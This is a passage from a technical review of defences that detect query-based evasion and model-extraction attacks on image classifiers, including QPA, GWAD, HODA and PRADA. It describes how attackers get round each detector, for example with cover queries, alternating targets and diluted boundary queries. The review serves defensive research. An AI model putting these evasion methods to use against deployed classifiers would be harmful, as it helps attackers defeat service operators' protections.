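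OARS had an average evasion rate of 4.1% against QPA across 24 pairings of attack and dataset, and it never succeeded in 13 of them. Its highest rates were 20% and 18%, both on CIFAR-10. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute these to images that the attacks could get misclassified within ten queries, before QPA had enough queries to judge. QPA can therefore miss short campaigns. This gap may be larger for malware classifiers, on which the researchers did not test QPA.

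Li, Zhang and colleagues consider two other ways to evade QPA. Larger steps would loosen the groups, but they also make attacks fail more often, as they did against the similarity detectors. An attacker could also spread a campaign over many days, because QPA clears its graph every 24 hours. They divide the average campaign of 6,721 queries by the roughly 20 an attacker could send each day before detection, and estimate that this would take 333 days per picture. The estimate is much lower for short campaigns. On CIFAR-10, SurFree, another label-only attack, needed an average of 167 queries and QPA took 45 to detect it, so the same calculation gives about four days.

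QPA's clearest advantage is that it raises fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic that contains similar pictures. When Li, Zhang and colleagues sent it frames from videos of people's faces, it wrongly flagged 0.23% of them, compared with 32% for Blacklight and 24% for PIHA. They explain that the frames form many scattered groups, while an attack forms one dense group.

### Delta similarity and GWAD

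Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the direction in which queries change. If *x*ᵢ is the *i*-th query, its update is the difference from the query before it, *δ*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ₋₁. Delta similarity, or DS, is the cosine of the angle between two successive updates:

DS = (*δ*ᵢ₋₁ · *δ*ᵢ) / (‖*δ*ᵢ₋₁‖ ‖*δ*ᵢ‖).

It is 1 when the updates point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

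Attacks produce characteristic values because two independent random noise vectors with thousands of components have almost the same length and are almost exactly perpendicular. For images with 3,072 values, a bound in the supplement to *Mind the Gap* implies that the cosine between two such vectors lies outside ±0.08 less than 0.1% of the time.

Suppose an attacker sends *x* + *u*₀, *x* + *u*₁ and *x* + *u*₂, where each *u* is a noise vector of length *L*. The updates are *u*₁ − *u*₀ and *u*₂ − *u*₁. Only *u*₁ appears in both, so their dot product is −*L*². Each update has length √2 *L*, so DS = −*L*² / (2*L*²) = −0.5. HopSkipJump produces this value while sampling around a point and values of 1 or −1 while searching along a straight line. NES, as Park and colleagues ran it, sends its noise in opposite pairs, *x* + *u*₀ followed by *x* − *u*₀, which gives about −0.71.

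Three unrelated photographs also give about −0.5 on average, for the same reason, but their values vary widely because photographs are much less regular than noise. On CIFAR-10 the mean was −0.49 and the standard deviation was 0.39. An attack therefore shows up as one or more narrow peaks, and a detector that used only the average could miss it.

The detector, Gradient Watch Adversarial Detection (GWAD), sorts the latest 256 values into 200 equal bins between −1 and 1, with an extra bin for values of exactly 1. A small neural network then classifies the histogram as one of six attacks or as ordinary traffic. Park and colleagues trained it on 1,500 histograms per attack. For ordinary traffic, they drew values from bell curves instead of using real queries. An operator can therefore train GWAD without customer data, but the network's training does not include the real ordinary traffic it will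 have to classify.

The six attacks were NES, HopSkipJump, the Boundary Attack, SimBA, Sign-OPT and Sign-Flip. GWAD detected each of them at 99.4% or more of randomly chosen checkpoints, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It also detected QEBA and SurFree, which were not in its training data, at every checkpoint. A network trained on CIFAR-10 worked on ImageNet too, because the angles depend more on the attack than on the pictures. With histograms of only 16 values, GWAD detected HopSkipJump every time and Sign-Flip 99.4% of the time, but Park and colleagues give no false positive rate for such a short window.

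In the same tests, Park and colleagues found that Blacklight flagged 24% of the Boundary Attack's queries on CIFAR-10. This is close to the figure from Li, Zhang and colleagues and far below the one from Blacklight's designers. For SurFree, however, Park and colleagues found that Blacklight flagged 99% of queries, while Li, Zhang and colleagues found 7%. Differences in how each team configured the attacks may explain gaps this large.

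Park and colleagues also measured how often each detector wrongly flagged ordinary pictures:

| Ordinary traffic | Blacklight | PIHA | GWAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled ImageNet photographs | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| Street scenes from a moving car | 2.17% | 1.43% | 0.00% |
| Infrared pictures from aircraft | 16.92% | Not applicable | 1.29% |
| People's heads in successive film frames | 25.47% | 26.19% | 17.99% |

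GWAD does best in every row, but it would still be unusable on traffic like the film frames. Smooth motion between frames also produces changes in a regular direction, which may be why GWAD misclassifies the frames as a search.

### Hiding the direction of a search

OARS fares badly against GWAD because moving the queries farther apart lengthens the updates but leaves the angles between them unchanged. As Park and colleagues increased the noise in the OARS version of NES, Blacklight's detection rate fell from 99% to 0%, while GWAD's stayed at 100%. The OARS versions of HopSkipJump and QEBA also never succeeded against GWAD, and the OARS version of the Square Attack, which uses the classifier's scores, succeeded 5% of the time. But Feng and colleagues designed OARS to find a similarity threshold, which GWAD doesn't have, so these results provide little evidence about an attacker who tries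 to disguise the angles.

The supplement to *Mind the Gap* tests such an attacker. Varying the strength of the noise from query to query left GWAD's detection rate above 99%. Varying the noise's average value eventually began to hide the attack, but also made it fail more often. GWAD detected NES and HopSkipJump every time until the variation exceeded 24% of the picture's brightness range. At 30%, NES succeeded only 10% of the time and HopSkipJump 62%, whereas the unmodified attacks had succeeded at least 98% of the time in the main tests.

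Cover queries are a more serious problem for GWAD, because an unrelated picture between two attack queries replaces the attack's update with a different one. GWAD still detected every attack with up to 1.5 cover queries per attack query, but the detection rate fell to about 80% with two and almost zero with ten. Cover queries also slow the attack. With 2.5 per attack query, Sign-OPT needed 7,095 queries for each success instead of 2,221.

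If the operator of a service with many users computed delta similarity over all traffic in order of arrival, other customers' queries would provide this cover without any effort from the attacker. GWAD by itself is therefore better suited to a separate query history for each account.

To counter cover queries, Park and colleagues add a screener that reduces each query to a tiny outline drawing, compares it with the last 100, and passes it to GWAD only if it resembles one of them. With ten cover queries for every attack query, the screener raised the detection rate to over 99%. But the screener is itself a similarity detector, and Park and colleagues did not test the combined system against OARS.

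### Several pictures in alternation

An attacker who wants several pictures misclassified can alternate between them, so that the queries for each picture hide the queries for the others. This takes far fewer queries than mixing in unrelated pictures, because every query contributes to one of the attacks.

The formula for delta similarity shows why this works. Let *a* and *b* be two pictures a distance *D* apart, and suppose the attacker sends *a* + *u*₀, *b* + *u*₁ and *a* + *u*₂. The updates are now (*b* − *a*) + (*u*₁ − *u*₀) and (*a* − *b*) + (*u*₂ − *u*₁), which gives

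DS ≈ −(*D*² + *L*²) / (*D*² + 2*L*²).

If the pictures are identical, *D* is zero and DS is −0.5, as before. If the distance between them is ten times the length of the noise, DS is −0.99, so the peak that GWAD learned to recognise moves almost to −1. A steady run of values near −1 is also unusual in ordinary traffic, so a network trained on alternating attacks might learn to detect an attack that switches between two pictures. But with many pictures in irregular order, most updates would be differences between unrelated photographs, and the values would spread out much as they do in ordinary traffic.

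In the supplement, the screener assigns each query to a channel based on its similarity to earlier queries. It then computes delta similarity within each channel, so the queries for picture *a* again form an unbroken sequence. Park and colleagues report over 99% accuracy against an attacker who alternates between two pictures. They describe this result as preliminary and give no figures for more than two pictures or for false positives.

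QPA works without such an extension because it links queries by similarity, regardless of the order in which they arrive. Li, Zhang and colleagues mixed the first 200 queries from each of four attacks into traffic that was 99% ordinary. QPA flagged an average of 94% of the attack queries when the attacks had different target pictures, and 97% when they shared one. Its average false positive rate was at most 0.07%.

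### Drift in the classifier's scores

The detector that Lee and colleagues published in June 2026 examines the order of the classifier's soft labels, which are the scores it gives each class. In an evasion attack, the score of the original class tends to drift because the attacker bases each query on earlier answers and tries to lower that score. Frames from a fixed camera are as similar to each other as attack queries are, but their scores should vary randomly around one level. The operator can see the scores even if the service returns only labels, so the method also applies to label-only attacks.

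The detector works in two phases. In the similarity phase, it collects queries that resemble each other into subsequences. Once a subsequence contains 15 queries, the detector notes which class the classifier gave the first of them and lists that class's score for every query. It then applies the Ljung–Box test, which checks whether the scores in a series are related to those a few steps earlier. If *n* is the number of scores and *ρ*ₖ the correlation between scores *k* steps apart, the test computes

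*Q* = *n*(*n* + 2) Σ *ρ*ₖ² / (*n* − *k*), for *k* from 1 to a chosen maximum.

The detector flags the subsequence if independent scores would produce such a large *Q* less than 2.5% of the time.

Suppose the score falls by the same amount with each of 15 queries, and the test compares only neighbouring scores. Then *ρ*₁ is 0.8 and *Q* is 11.7. A *Q* that large would occur by chance about 0.06% of the time, so the detector raises an alarm. For a camera whose scores have a correlation of 0.2, *Q* is 0.7, which would occur by chance about 40% of the time, so the detector raises no alarm.

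Because the score test removes false alarms, the similarity phase can accept looser matches and so catch attackers who spread their queries out. In the traffic with camera stills, this detector flagged nearly all the attack queries. Its average false positive rate was zero on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet, far below that of Blacklight at its recommended settings. It identified attacks after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet.

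That test was easier than it looks because Lee and colleagues had shuffled the camera stills, which removes any gradual trend in the scores, such as one that slowly changing daylight might cause. A separate test used 100 sequences of 50 successive stills and 100 sequences made by adding random noise to one picture. The detector flagged none of these sequences with either classifier, while Blacklight flagged at least 96 of the 100 camera sequences. If all 400 results (200 sequences with two classifiers) had reached the score test, a threshold of 2.5% should have flagged about ten by chance, so the similarity phase probably stopped many of them first. This test does not show how the detector would handle a camera that runs from dawn to noon.

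Lowering the threshold to reduce false alarms can also make the detector miss many attacks. When Lee and colleagues calibrated the threshold on sequences of 15 queries, a setting of 2.5% detected every attack and wrongly flagged 2% of ordinary sequences. At 1% there were no false alarms, but the detection rate fell to 52%.

To hide the drift, an attacker would have to make the order of the queries independent of the answers, at least over short stretches, and so give up some of the feedback that makes the search efficient. Attacks that sample in batches, such as HopSkipJump, already do this in part, since the order of the queries within a batch carries no information. The detector still caught HopSkipJump, but Lee and colleagues did not test an attack designed to disguise the scores.

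Their test of OARS covered only the similarity phase, with 20 pictures from each dataset and a limit of 50,000 queries per attack. To avoid detection, OARS needed noise about twice as wide as against Blacklight, and it never succeeded. On CIFAR-10 this proves little, because OARS never succeeded against Blacklight either, although Li, Zhang and colleagues had found that it usually did. The ImageNet results are more convincing, because there OARS succeeded against Blacklight 35% of the time with HopSkipJump and 55% with the Boundary Attack.

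### What an approximate search can miss

Like Blacklight's fingerprints, the similarity phase is an approximation and can miss related queries. Lee and colleagues define the distance between two pictures as the distance between their two most similar patches, but the detector compares only a sample of patches. If each picture has *N* patches, the sample contains *r*, and *α* pairs of patches match best, their approximation for the chance of missing all those pairs is

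((*N* − *r*) / *N*)^*α*.

With their CIFAR-10 settings, *N* is about 203 and *r* is 45. The chance of a miss is under 1% if 20 pairs match, but 78% if only one does. An attacker can therefore exploit the search by reducing the number of matching patches, without making a query look very different. Lee and colleagues' randomised rounding makes this harder but doesn't remove the limits of sampling.

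Such errors could also harm QPA and GWAD's screener. If QPA fails to detect that two queries are similar, it doesn't link them and has no tree to examine. If the screener fails to detect the similarity, GWAD never receives the query.

No independent tests of GWAD or of Lee and colleagues' detector seem to have appeared yet. Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026) tested QPA independently in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. Disguising attack queries with unrelated picture content substantially lowered detection rates and raised attack success for several stateful defences, including QPA. Randomly cropping and resizing inputs was a partial remedy, reducing attack success rates by up to 26.5%.

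## Closeness to the decision boundary

An attacker learns most from queries close to the decision boundary, where either label is possible, and almost nothing from queries deep inside a class, where the label is predictable. Attackers therefore tend to send a much larger share of their queries near the boundary than ordinary customers do, and a defender can count those queries.

### What boundary points reveal

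A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input *x* by a weight, adds a constant *b*, and picks the label from the sign of the total, *w*·*x* + *b*. Suppose an attacker starts at a point *x*₀ and changes only feature *i* until the label flips. The necessary change is

*t*ᵢ = −(*w*·*x*₀ + *b*) / *w*ᵢ.

The numerator is the same for every feature, so the changes show the relative weights. If one feature has to change by 0.2 and another by 0.4, the first has twice the weight. Quiring, Arp and Rieck (2017) explain in *Fraternal Twins* that an attacker can reconstruct the whole classifier with one such search per feature, a method that Lowd and Meek published in 2005.

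Each query in a search can halve the interval that contains the boundary. If the feature runs from 0 to 1, the first query is at most 1/2 from the boundary, the second at most 1/4, and the tenth at most about 1/1,000. At least six of the ten queries are within 0.05 of the boundary. If a customer's values were spread evenly over the range, about one in ten would be that close.

Label-only evasion attacks such as HopSkipJump also have to search at the boundary, where small changes can flip the label.

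### Measuring the distance

For a linear classifier, the distance from an input to the boundary is

|*w*·*x* + *b*| / ‖*w*‖.

With weights (3, 4) and *b* = −10, for example, the input (2, 3) is 8/5 = 1.6 from the boundary.

Neural networks have curved boundaries with no such formula, so defenders use substitutes. The simplest is the gap between the two highest class scores, *p*₁ − *p*₂, which is zero on the boundary. In 2022 Xiu-Chuan Li and three co-authors proposed Boundary Detection, which flags accounts that send many queries with a small gap.

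Lee and colleagues object that this alarm may come too late, because an attacker whose queries reach the boundary is close to success and can still switch to another account or a substitute model. The objection applies to attacks that start from the original picture and gradually lower its score. It applies less to HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack, which work along the boundary from early on. In Lee and colleagues' tests without a defence, HopSkipJump needed 20,000 to 24,000 queries per adversarial image and the Boundary Attack needed 30,000 to 35,000, which leaves plenty of time for an alarm.

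But Lee and colleagues didn't test Boundary Detection, and I found no tests of boundary-based detectors from 2025 or 2026. The main measurements are from 2018 and 2021, and both concern extraction.

### Counting queries inside a margin

The older of these defences comes from digital watermarking, in which the owner of a picture or recording hides a pattern in it to identify copies. A watermark detector is a classifier that labels each file marked or unmarked, and someone who wants to remove the mark has to search for the detector's decision boundary. In 2014 Barni and colleagues proposed a defence that counts queries in a narrow strip around that boundary. *Forgotten Siblings* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2018) applied the idea to decision trees.

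A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether a petal is longer than 2.5 cm, until it reaches a final answer, called a leaf. Each leaf covers a box-shaped region of inputs. The attack, which Tramèr and colleagues had used in 2016 to copy trees from the commercial service BigML, relies on confidence scores that let the attacker tell the leaves apart. The attacker varies one feature at a time to search for the edges of each box, which also reveals the neighbouring boxes.

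Quiring and colleagues add a margin along the edges of each box. Its width depends on how the training data are distributed in that region. Each leaf counts the queries it receives, *n*, and how many of them fall in the margin, *m*. With *L* leaves, the indicator is the average share:

*φ* = (1/*L*) Σ *m*/*n*, over all leaves.

The defence raises an alarm when *φ* exceeds 0.3. The 2017 preprint defines *φ* as the share of queries that fall inside the margin. The published version instead describes a ratio of queries inside the margin to queries outside it, and a ratio of 0.3 would correspond to a share of only 23%.

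Quiring and colleagues tested the defence on five small public datasets. They used half of each to build the tree and set the margins, and the other half as an honest customer's queries. The honest customer's *φ* never exceeded 0.2. When the defence blocked the attacker after an alarm, the averages over five runs were:

| Dataset | Leaves in the tree | Queries to copy the undefended tree | Queries with blocking | Share of leaves copied with blocking |
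|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4.6 | 108 | 38 | 9% |
| Carseats | 13.2 | 871 | 148 | 20% |
| College | 18.8 | 2,216 | 244 | 10% |
| Orange Juice | 59.0 | 4,804 | 846 | 20% |
| Wine Quality | 89.4 | 9,615 | 978 | 11% |

They also tried giving the attacker random answers after the alarm instead of refusing to answer. The search then kept finding boundaries that did not exist and had copied no more leaves when they stopped it after a million queries.

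The results are good, but the gap between 0.2 for honest customers and the threshold of 0.3 is small, and the honest queries came from the same tables as the training data. Quiring and colleagues tested only decision trees, though they suggest the method would also work for support vector machines. A neural network doesn't divide its inputs into boxes as a decision tree does, so the defender would have to define the margin another way, such as by the score gap.

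### Query difficulty and HODA

Another substitute is how late in training a network settles on a label. Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues (2021), in *HODA*, save copies of the classifier at intervals during training and later run every query through all of them. If *F*ⱼ(*x*) is the label from copy *j*, counting from zero, then

hardness(*x*) = the smallest *h* for which *F*ⱼ(*x*) = *F*ₕ(*x*) for all *j* > *h*.

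If five copies, numbered 0 to 4, label a picture cat, dog, cat, cat and cat, its hardness is 2, because the label stays the same from copy 2 onwards. The defender doesn't need to know the correct label.

When Sadeghzadeh and colleagues plotted the CIFAR-10 test images according to the network's outputs, most easy images lay inside dense clusters and most hard ones lay at the sparse borders between them. Hard images were also misclassified more often. One network, trained for 100 passes through the data, correctly labelled 99.9% of the images whose labels it settled on in the first ten passes, but only 55% of those settled in the last ten.

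Most CIFAR-10 images were hard for a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Hardness therefore reflects how unfamiliar an input is as well as how close it is to the decision boundary, which makes HODA similar in part to out-of-distribution scores.

HODA keeps a histogram of hardness for each account and compares it with the average histogram for ordinary queries. The measure of difference is the Pearson distance,

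PD(*X*, *Y*) = 1 − cov(*X*, *Y*) / (*σ*ₓ *σ*ᵧ),

where cov is the covariance of the two histograms and *σ* the standard deviation of each. It is 0 when the histograms have the same shape and can reach 2 when they are opposites. To set the threshold, Sadeghzadeh and colleagues draw 40,000 random batches of ordinary pictures and take the largest distance between any batch and the average. They therefore need no examples of attacks.

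In this invented example with five saved copies, the attacker sends few easy pictures:

| Queries | Hardness 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Distance from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 60% | 15% | 10% | 8% | 7% | 0 |
| One customer | 55% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 0.01 |
| One attacker | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 1.83 |

HODA's actual threshold for five copies and 100 queries on CIFAR-10 was 0.044, so it would flag only the attacker.

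Sadeghzadeh and colleagues simulated 10,000 customers, and 10,000 attackers for each type of attack. Two attacks made new queries by altering earlier ones, and the third, Knockoff Nets, sent pictures from one of two public collections. With 11 saved copies, HODA flagged every attacker after 100 queries on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and wrongly flagged 0.02% of customers. After 50 queries, it detected at least 99.7% of attackers on CIFAR-10 and 89% on CIFAR-100. A smaller version with five copies needed 200 queries to detect at least 99% of attackers in every group.

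HODA's main advantage is detecting extraction with unrelated pictures, which similarity detectors miss. PRADA, a 2019 detector, checks whether the distances between an account's queries follow a bell curve. On CIFAR-10, it caught at least 94% of the attackers who altered earlier queries, but at most 4.4% of those using Knockoff Nets, which sends unrelated pictures, even after 500 queries. Knockoff Nets was also the more damaging attack. With 50,000 queries and full scores, it produced copies that were about 79% to 80% accurate, compared with at most 43% for the other two attacks. With only 100 answers to learn from, its copies were less than 18% accurate.

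HODA stores only a short list of counts for each account, not the customer's pictures. But the operator has to run five or 11 classifiers, which can run at the same time, on every query.

There is much less evidence about evasion. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues created 10,000 adversarial pictures with each of four methods that have full access to the model. Their hardness histograms differed greatly from those of ordinary pictures, even though the changes to the pictures were very small. But these were finished adversarial inputs, and the queries used to find one might have a different histogram.

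### How cover queries dilute the signal

Suppose 2% of ordinary queries and 40% of campaign queries fall within a set margin of the decision boundary. In 100 queries, an ordinary account would average about two inside the margin, and an attacker's account about 40. An alarm triggered by nine or more would flag roughly one ordinary account in 5,000 and practically every campaign.

Now suppose the attacker adds nine cover queries for each campaign query, and the cover queries fall inside the margin as often as ordinary ones do. The attacker's share becomes

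0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8%.

The defender would now expect about six margin queries in 100, and the alarm would catch only about one such account in ten.

A longer history would make the attacker detectable again in this example. Over 1,000 queries, the expected counts are 20 for an ordinary account and 58 for the attacker. An alarm at 38 would again flag about one ordinary account in 5,000, but it would catch nearly every diluted campaign. By then the attacker would have sent only 100 useful queries. But the calculation assumes that every ordinary account has the same 2% rate. If an honest customer's rate is 6%, a longer history would not distinguish that customer from the attacker.

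Quiring and colleagues' defence is harder to dilute because it averages over leaves. The attacker has to send cover queries to leaves they haven't found yet. Even with 40 random cover queries per attack query, the attacker copied less than half of each of the four larger trees.

### Honest queries near the boundary

Some customers have good reasons to send hard cases. A hospital might use a classifier only for scans its doctors disagree on, and a website might submit only posts its moderators find borderline. An indicator that compares every account with one average could flag both. Giving each customer a separate baseline would help, but a new customer has no baseline, and an attacker could try to send hard cases from the start so that they look normal for its account.

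Changes in the data, known as drift, cause similar errors. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues simulated customers who sent a CIFAR-10 classifier images from a different dataset, STL10, without the one class that CIFAR-10 lacks. The classifier's task was unchanged, but HODA wrongly flagged 5.27% of these customers, more than 250 times the rate for customers who sent CIFAR-10 images. Raising the threshold from 0.154 to 0.25 removed nearly all of these errors with almost no loss of detection. An operator would need examples of the changed traffic to know that the new threshold was right.

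Another weakness of the score gap is that a network's scores can be too confident. If a two-class classifier's raw outputs for an input differ by 1, the usual conversion to probabilities gives scores of 73% and 27%, a gap of 46 points. Multiplying all the network's raw outputs by five would leave its labels and boundary unchanged but widen the gap to almost 99 points. A fixed rule that flags gaps below 50 points would catch the query in the first case and miss it in the second.

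The defender can avoid this problem by defining the margin as, say, the 2% of ordinary queries with the smallest gaps. When there are two classes, multiplying all the outputs by the same number doesn't change which queries those are. This definition wouldn't help if the network were overconfident only about certain kinds of input, such as the strange pictures an attacker might send.

### What avoiding the boundary costs an attacker

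To stay away from the boundary, an attacker must know roughly where it is. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues argue that attackers can't determine how hard their queries are without access to the classifier. But their measurements suggest that a gray-box attacker with the training data could make a useful estimate. When networks of different designs were trained on the same data, the hardness of pictures correlated across networks at about 0.77 on CIFAR-10 and 0.69 on CIFAR-100.

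Staying outside the margin also makes the search less precise. In the linear example, suppose changing either of two features by 0.5 flips the label, and the attacker stops searching 0.05 from the boundary on either side. The attacker then knows only that each required change is between 0.45 and 0.55, so the estimated ratio of the two weights could be wrong by up to 22%. With images, a less precise search usually makes the final change more visible. Some recent label-only attacks compare search directions without locating the boundary exactly, so fewer of their queries may fall inside a narrow margin.

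Malware attackers may lose less, because changing a single yes-or-no feature can move a file across the margin without any query landing inside it. Neither Quiring and colleagues nor Sadeghzadeh and colleagues tested malware classifiers.

In extraction, how much an attacker loses by avoiding the boundary depends on what the copy is for. An attacker who wants to use it to prepare evasive inputs needs its boundary to match the original's, while one who only wants a free substitute for a paid service can tolerate errors there. If 2% of ordinary inputs fall inside the margin, a copy that matches the original everywhere else will agree with it on at least 98% of them. Training such a copy without hard examples may still be difficult, since Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot found in 2019 that hard examples can improve accuracy on many tasks.

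## Out-of-distribution scores

An attacker who wants to copy a classifier often has none of its training data and has to send other inputs, such as synthetic ones or photographs from an unrelated public collection. An out-of-distribution score measures how unusual those queries are, whether or not they lie near the decision boundary.

Out-of-distribution scores can measure whether a single query is unlike the classifier's training data or whether a batch of queries is unlike ordinary traffic. The two are easy to confuse, but they can give different results. If a customer sends a dog-breed classifier 1,500 photographs of poodles, every picture is a typical dog photograph, but the batch is unlike a normal day's traffic. If customers regularly upload blurred pictures and the occasional cat, a batch with a few of these is ordinary, even if the training set has nothing like them.

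### The classifier's own confidence

The simplest score for a single query is the classifier's highest class score. If the scores are *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, the detector treats the query as out of distribution when

max *p*ᵢ ≤ *τ*,

where *τ* is a threshold that the defender chooses. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, compared this score for three kinds of query to a CIFAR-10 classifier. Ordinary test images mostly received high scores. Scores were lower for CIFAR-100 pictures and for synthetic pictures that an attacker makes by altering a few real ones.

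With two classes, the highest score carries the same information as the gap between the two scores, since the gap is 2*p*₁ − 1. The score therefore can't distinguish a strange picture from a borderline one, and it has the same problem with overconfident networks. Kariyappa and Qureshi try to correct this with outlier exposure, a training method that shows the classifier a collection of irrelevant pictures and penalises it for being confident about them. The training loss is

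*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + *λL*(*f*(*x′*), *U*),

where *x* is a training picture with label *y*, *x′* is an irrelevant picture, and *U* gives every class the same probability. The constant *λ* sets how much the second term counts. In a ten-class classifier, the ideal answer to an irrelevant picture is 10% for each class.

The adaptive misinformation defence answers suspicious queries instead of refusing them. It uses a second network, trained to give the correct class as low a score as possible, and shifts gradually from the real classifier to this network as a query looks more suspicious. Attackers then train their copy of the classifier on wrong labels.

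An earlier defence, Prediction Poisoning, mixes some misleading probabilities into every answer. If the classifier gives "cat" 90% and the mixture is 40% misleading, "cat" still gets at least 54%, so the attacker learns the right label. In a test on flower photographs in 17 classes, both defended classifiers were about 91% accurate, but copies were 63.6% accurate under Prediction Poisoning and 14.3% accurate under adaptive misinformation. Across their tests, Kariyappa and Qureshi report that adaptive misinformation lowered the accuracy of copies by up to 40% and accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%.

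Adaptive misinformation needs no query history, so spreading the queries over many accounts doesn't help the attacker. But a false positive does more harm than a mistaken refusal would, because the customer gets a wrong answer and has no way of knowing it. The honest users in this test sent pictures from the same collection as the training data. The 0.5% may therefore understate how many wrong answers would go to customers whose pictures have drifted, like the simulated customers that HODA wrongly flagged.

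### A separate filter for single queries

A defender can also train a second classifier to recognise irrelevant queries. Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019), in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, built such a filter against Knockoff Nets, the extraction attack that sends unrelated pictures. They replaced the last layer of a large network already trained on ImageNet, then trained only the new layer to separate the protected classifier's training pictures from 90,000 ImageNet photographs. This training takes minutes on an ordinary processor once the network has processed the pictures.

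In tests of the filter on five classifiers, the attacker sent 10,000 other ImageNet photographs, and honest customers sent each classifier's own test pictures. The last column below gives the detection rate of the plain confidence score, without outlier exposure, at the same false positive rate.

| Classifier | Labels also in ImageNet | Attack queries detected | Ordinary queries wrongly flagged | Attack queries detected by confidence alone |
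|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | None | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Traffic signs | None | 99% | 1% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 96% | 4% | 28% |
| Bird species | 1% | 93% | 7% | 48% |
| Caltech, 256 everyday categories | 42% | 63% | 44% | 87% |

On retinal scans, the confidence score flagged attack queries no more often than real scans. On Caltech, it did better than the filter only because the comparison allowed a 44% false positive rate. At a 5% rate, it detected 13% of the attack queries.

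The filter's results barely changed when the attacker used OpenImages, another general photo collection that it hadn't seen in training. Its false positive rates are high for a filter that judges every query separately. At 1%, the invented service would wrongly flag 10,000 of its million ordinary queries a day. Counting flags by account would help, but the operator would then have to keep a history for each account. Atli and colleagues consider it an advantage that the filter keeps no history, because this makes it immune to Sybil attacks.

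The Caltech result shows how the filter performs when the attacker's pictures resemble the training data. Atli and colleagues argue, without measuring it, that if the attacker has plenty of unlabelled pictures from nearly the same distribution, the share of ordinary queries that the filter correctly passes would fall to 50%. Strictly, the operator could still choose any false positive rate, but the detection rate would equal it, so the filter would do no better than flagging queries at random.

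Most ways of avoiding a detector make an attack less efficient, but using more relevant pictures usually improves the copy. When Atli and colleagues sent retinal scans to the other four classifiers, the copies were 3.9% to 41.9% accurate. With ImageNet photographs, they were 71% to 95% accurate. The attacker has to get relevant data, but Atli and colleagues consider this a weak obstacle because public datasets, search engines and commercial data vendors can supply it.

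The evidence for these scores is mostly about extraction attacks. A finished evasive image has to look normal, so a score based on a single query has less to detect. For malware, MalProtect uses the loss of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce ordinary inputs, as one of several indicators.

### Why a batch can reveal more

A limit from statistics explains why a batch can succeed where a single query fails. Let *P* be the distribution of ordinary queries and *Q* that of attack queries. The total variation distance between them, TV(*P*, *Q*), is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of inputs. For any detector that examines one query,

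detection rate − false positive rate ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*).

If the distance is 0.02, a detector with a false positive rate of 1% can detect at most 3% of attack queries. For a batch of *n* independent queries, the right-hand side can grow to *n* × TV(*P*, *Q*), capped at 1. With 1,500 queries, a distance of 0.02 no longer rules out near-perfect detection. If the two distributions are identical, the limit is zero for a batch of any size.

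### PRADA and the shape of distances

In *PRADA* (2018), Juuti, Szyller and colleagues published what they believed was the first general detector of model extraction. They designed it for attackers who have few real inputs and so have to make synthetic ones.

PRADA works in three steps. For each new query, it measures the distance to the account's stored queries that received the same label, and records the smallest. When it has about 100 of these minimum distances, it drops the extreme ones and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, which measures how closely a sample matches a bell curve. If *d*₍₁₎ to *d*₍ₙ₎ are the distances in increasing order and *d̄* is their mean, the test computes

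*W* = (Σ *a*ᵢ*d*₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (*d*ᵢ − *d̄*)²,

where the constants *a*ᵢ depend only on the sample size. *W* is close to 1 for a bell curve and lower for other shapes. PRADA raises an alarm when *W* falls below a threshold, which the operator sets using ordinary traffic.

Papernot and colleagues' 2017 attack, one of those Juuti and colleagues tested, shows why this works. It makes each synthetic picture by changing every pixel of an earlier one by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, the new picture is always about 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the earlier one. The number of pictures doubles each round, so after three rounds seven-eighths are synthetic, and the distances cluster around one value.

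With only five distances, the effect on *W* is already large:

| Account | Minimum distances | *W* |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 | 0.99 |
| Attacker | 2.8, 2.8, 2.8, 2.8, 9 | 0.55 |

Juuti and colleagues reported that PRADA detected every extraction attack published up to then, with no false positives.

The result did not hold for attackers with real pictures. PRADA never compares an account's queries with the training data or with other customers' traffic. A thousand photographs of clothing are out of distribution for a digit classifier, but the distances between them can still form a bell curve. *D-ADD* (2025) illustrates this with Knockoff Nets, using clothing pictures against a digit classifier and CIFAR-100 pictures against a CIFAR-10 classifier. It concludes that PRADA is unsuitable for such attacks, which agrees with the HODA tests. Atli and colleagues, who include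 all four of PRADA's designers, also say that PRADA doesn't generalise to this attack.

An adaptive attacker can defeat PRADA even with synthetic queries by adding other queries until the distances, the only signal PRADA uses, have the expected distribution. The attacker can easily check this in advance, because *W* depends only on their own queries and the labels they received. The extra queries cost money and may contribute little to the copy, so PRADA still makes extraction more expensive.

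### The MMD test on windows of traffic

Recent work compares batches of queries with ordinary traffic. The two main tests from 2026 concern language models, not image or malware classifiers, so their figures don't transfer directly. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) comes closer to classifiers because many of its queries belong to text-classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive.

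Their detector collects 1,500 queries into a window, which may come from one account or many. An existing language network turns each query into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The detector then compares the window with equally large batches of past ordinary queries, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For a reference batch *x*₁ to *x*ₘ and a window *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, it is

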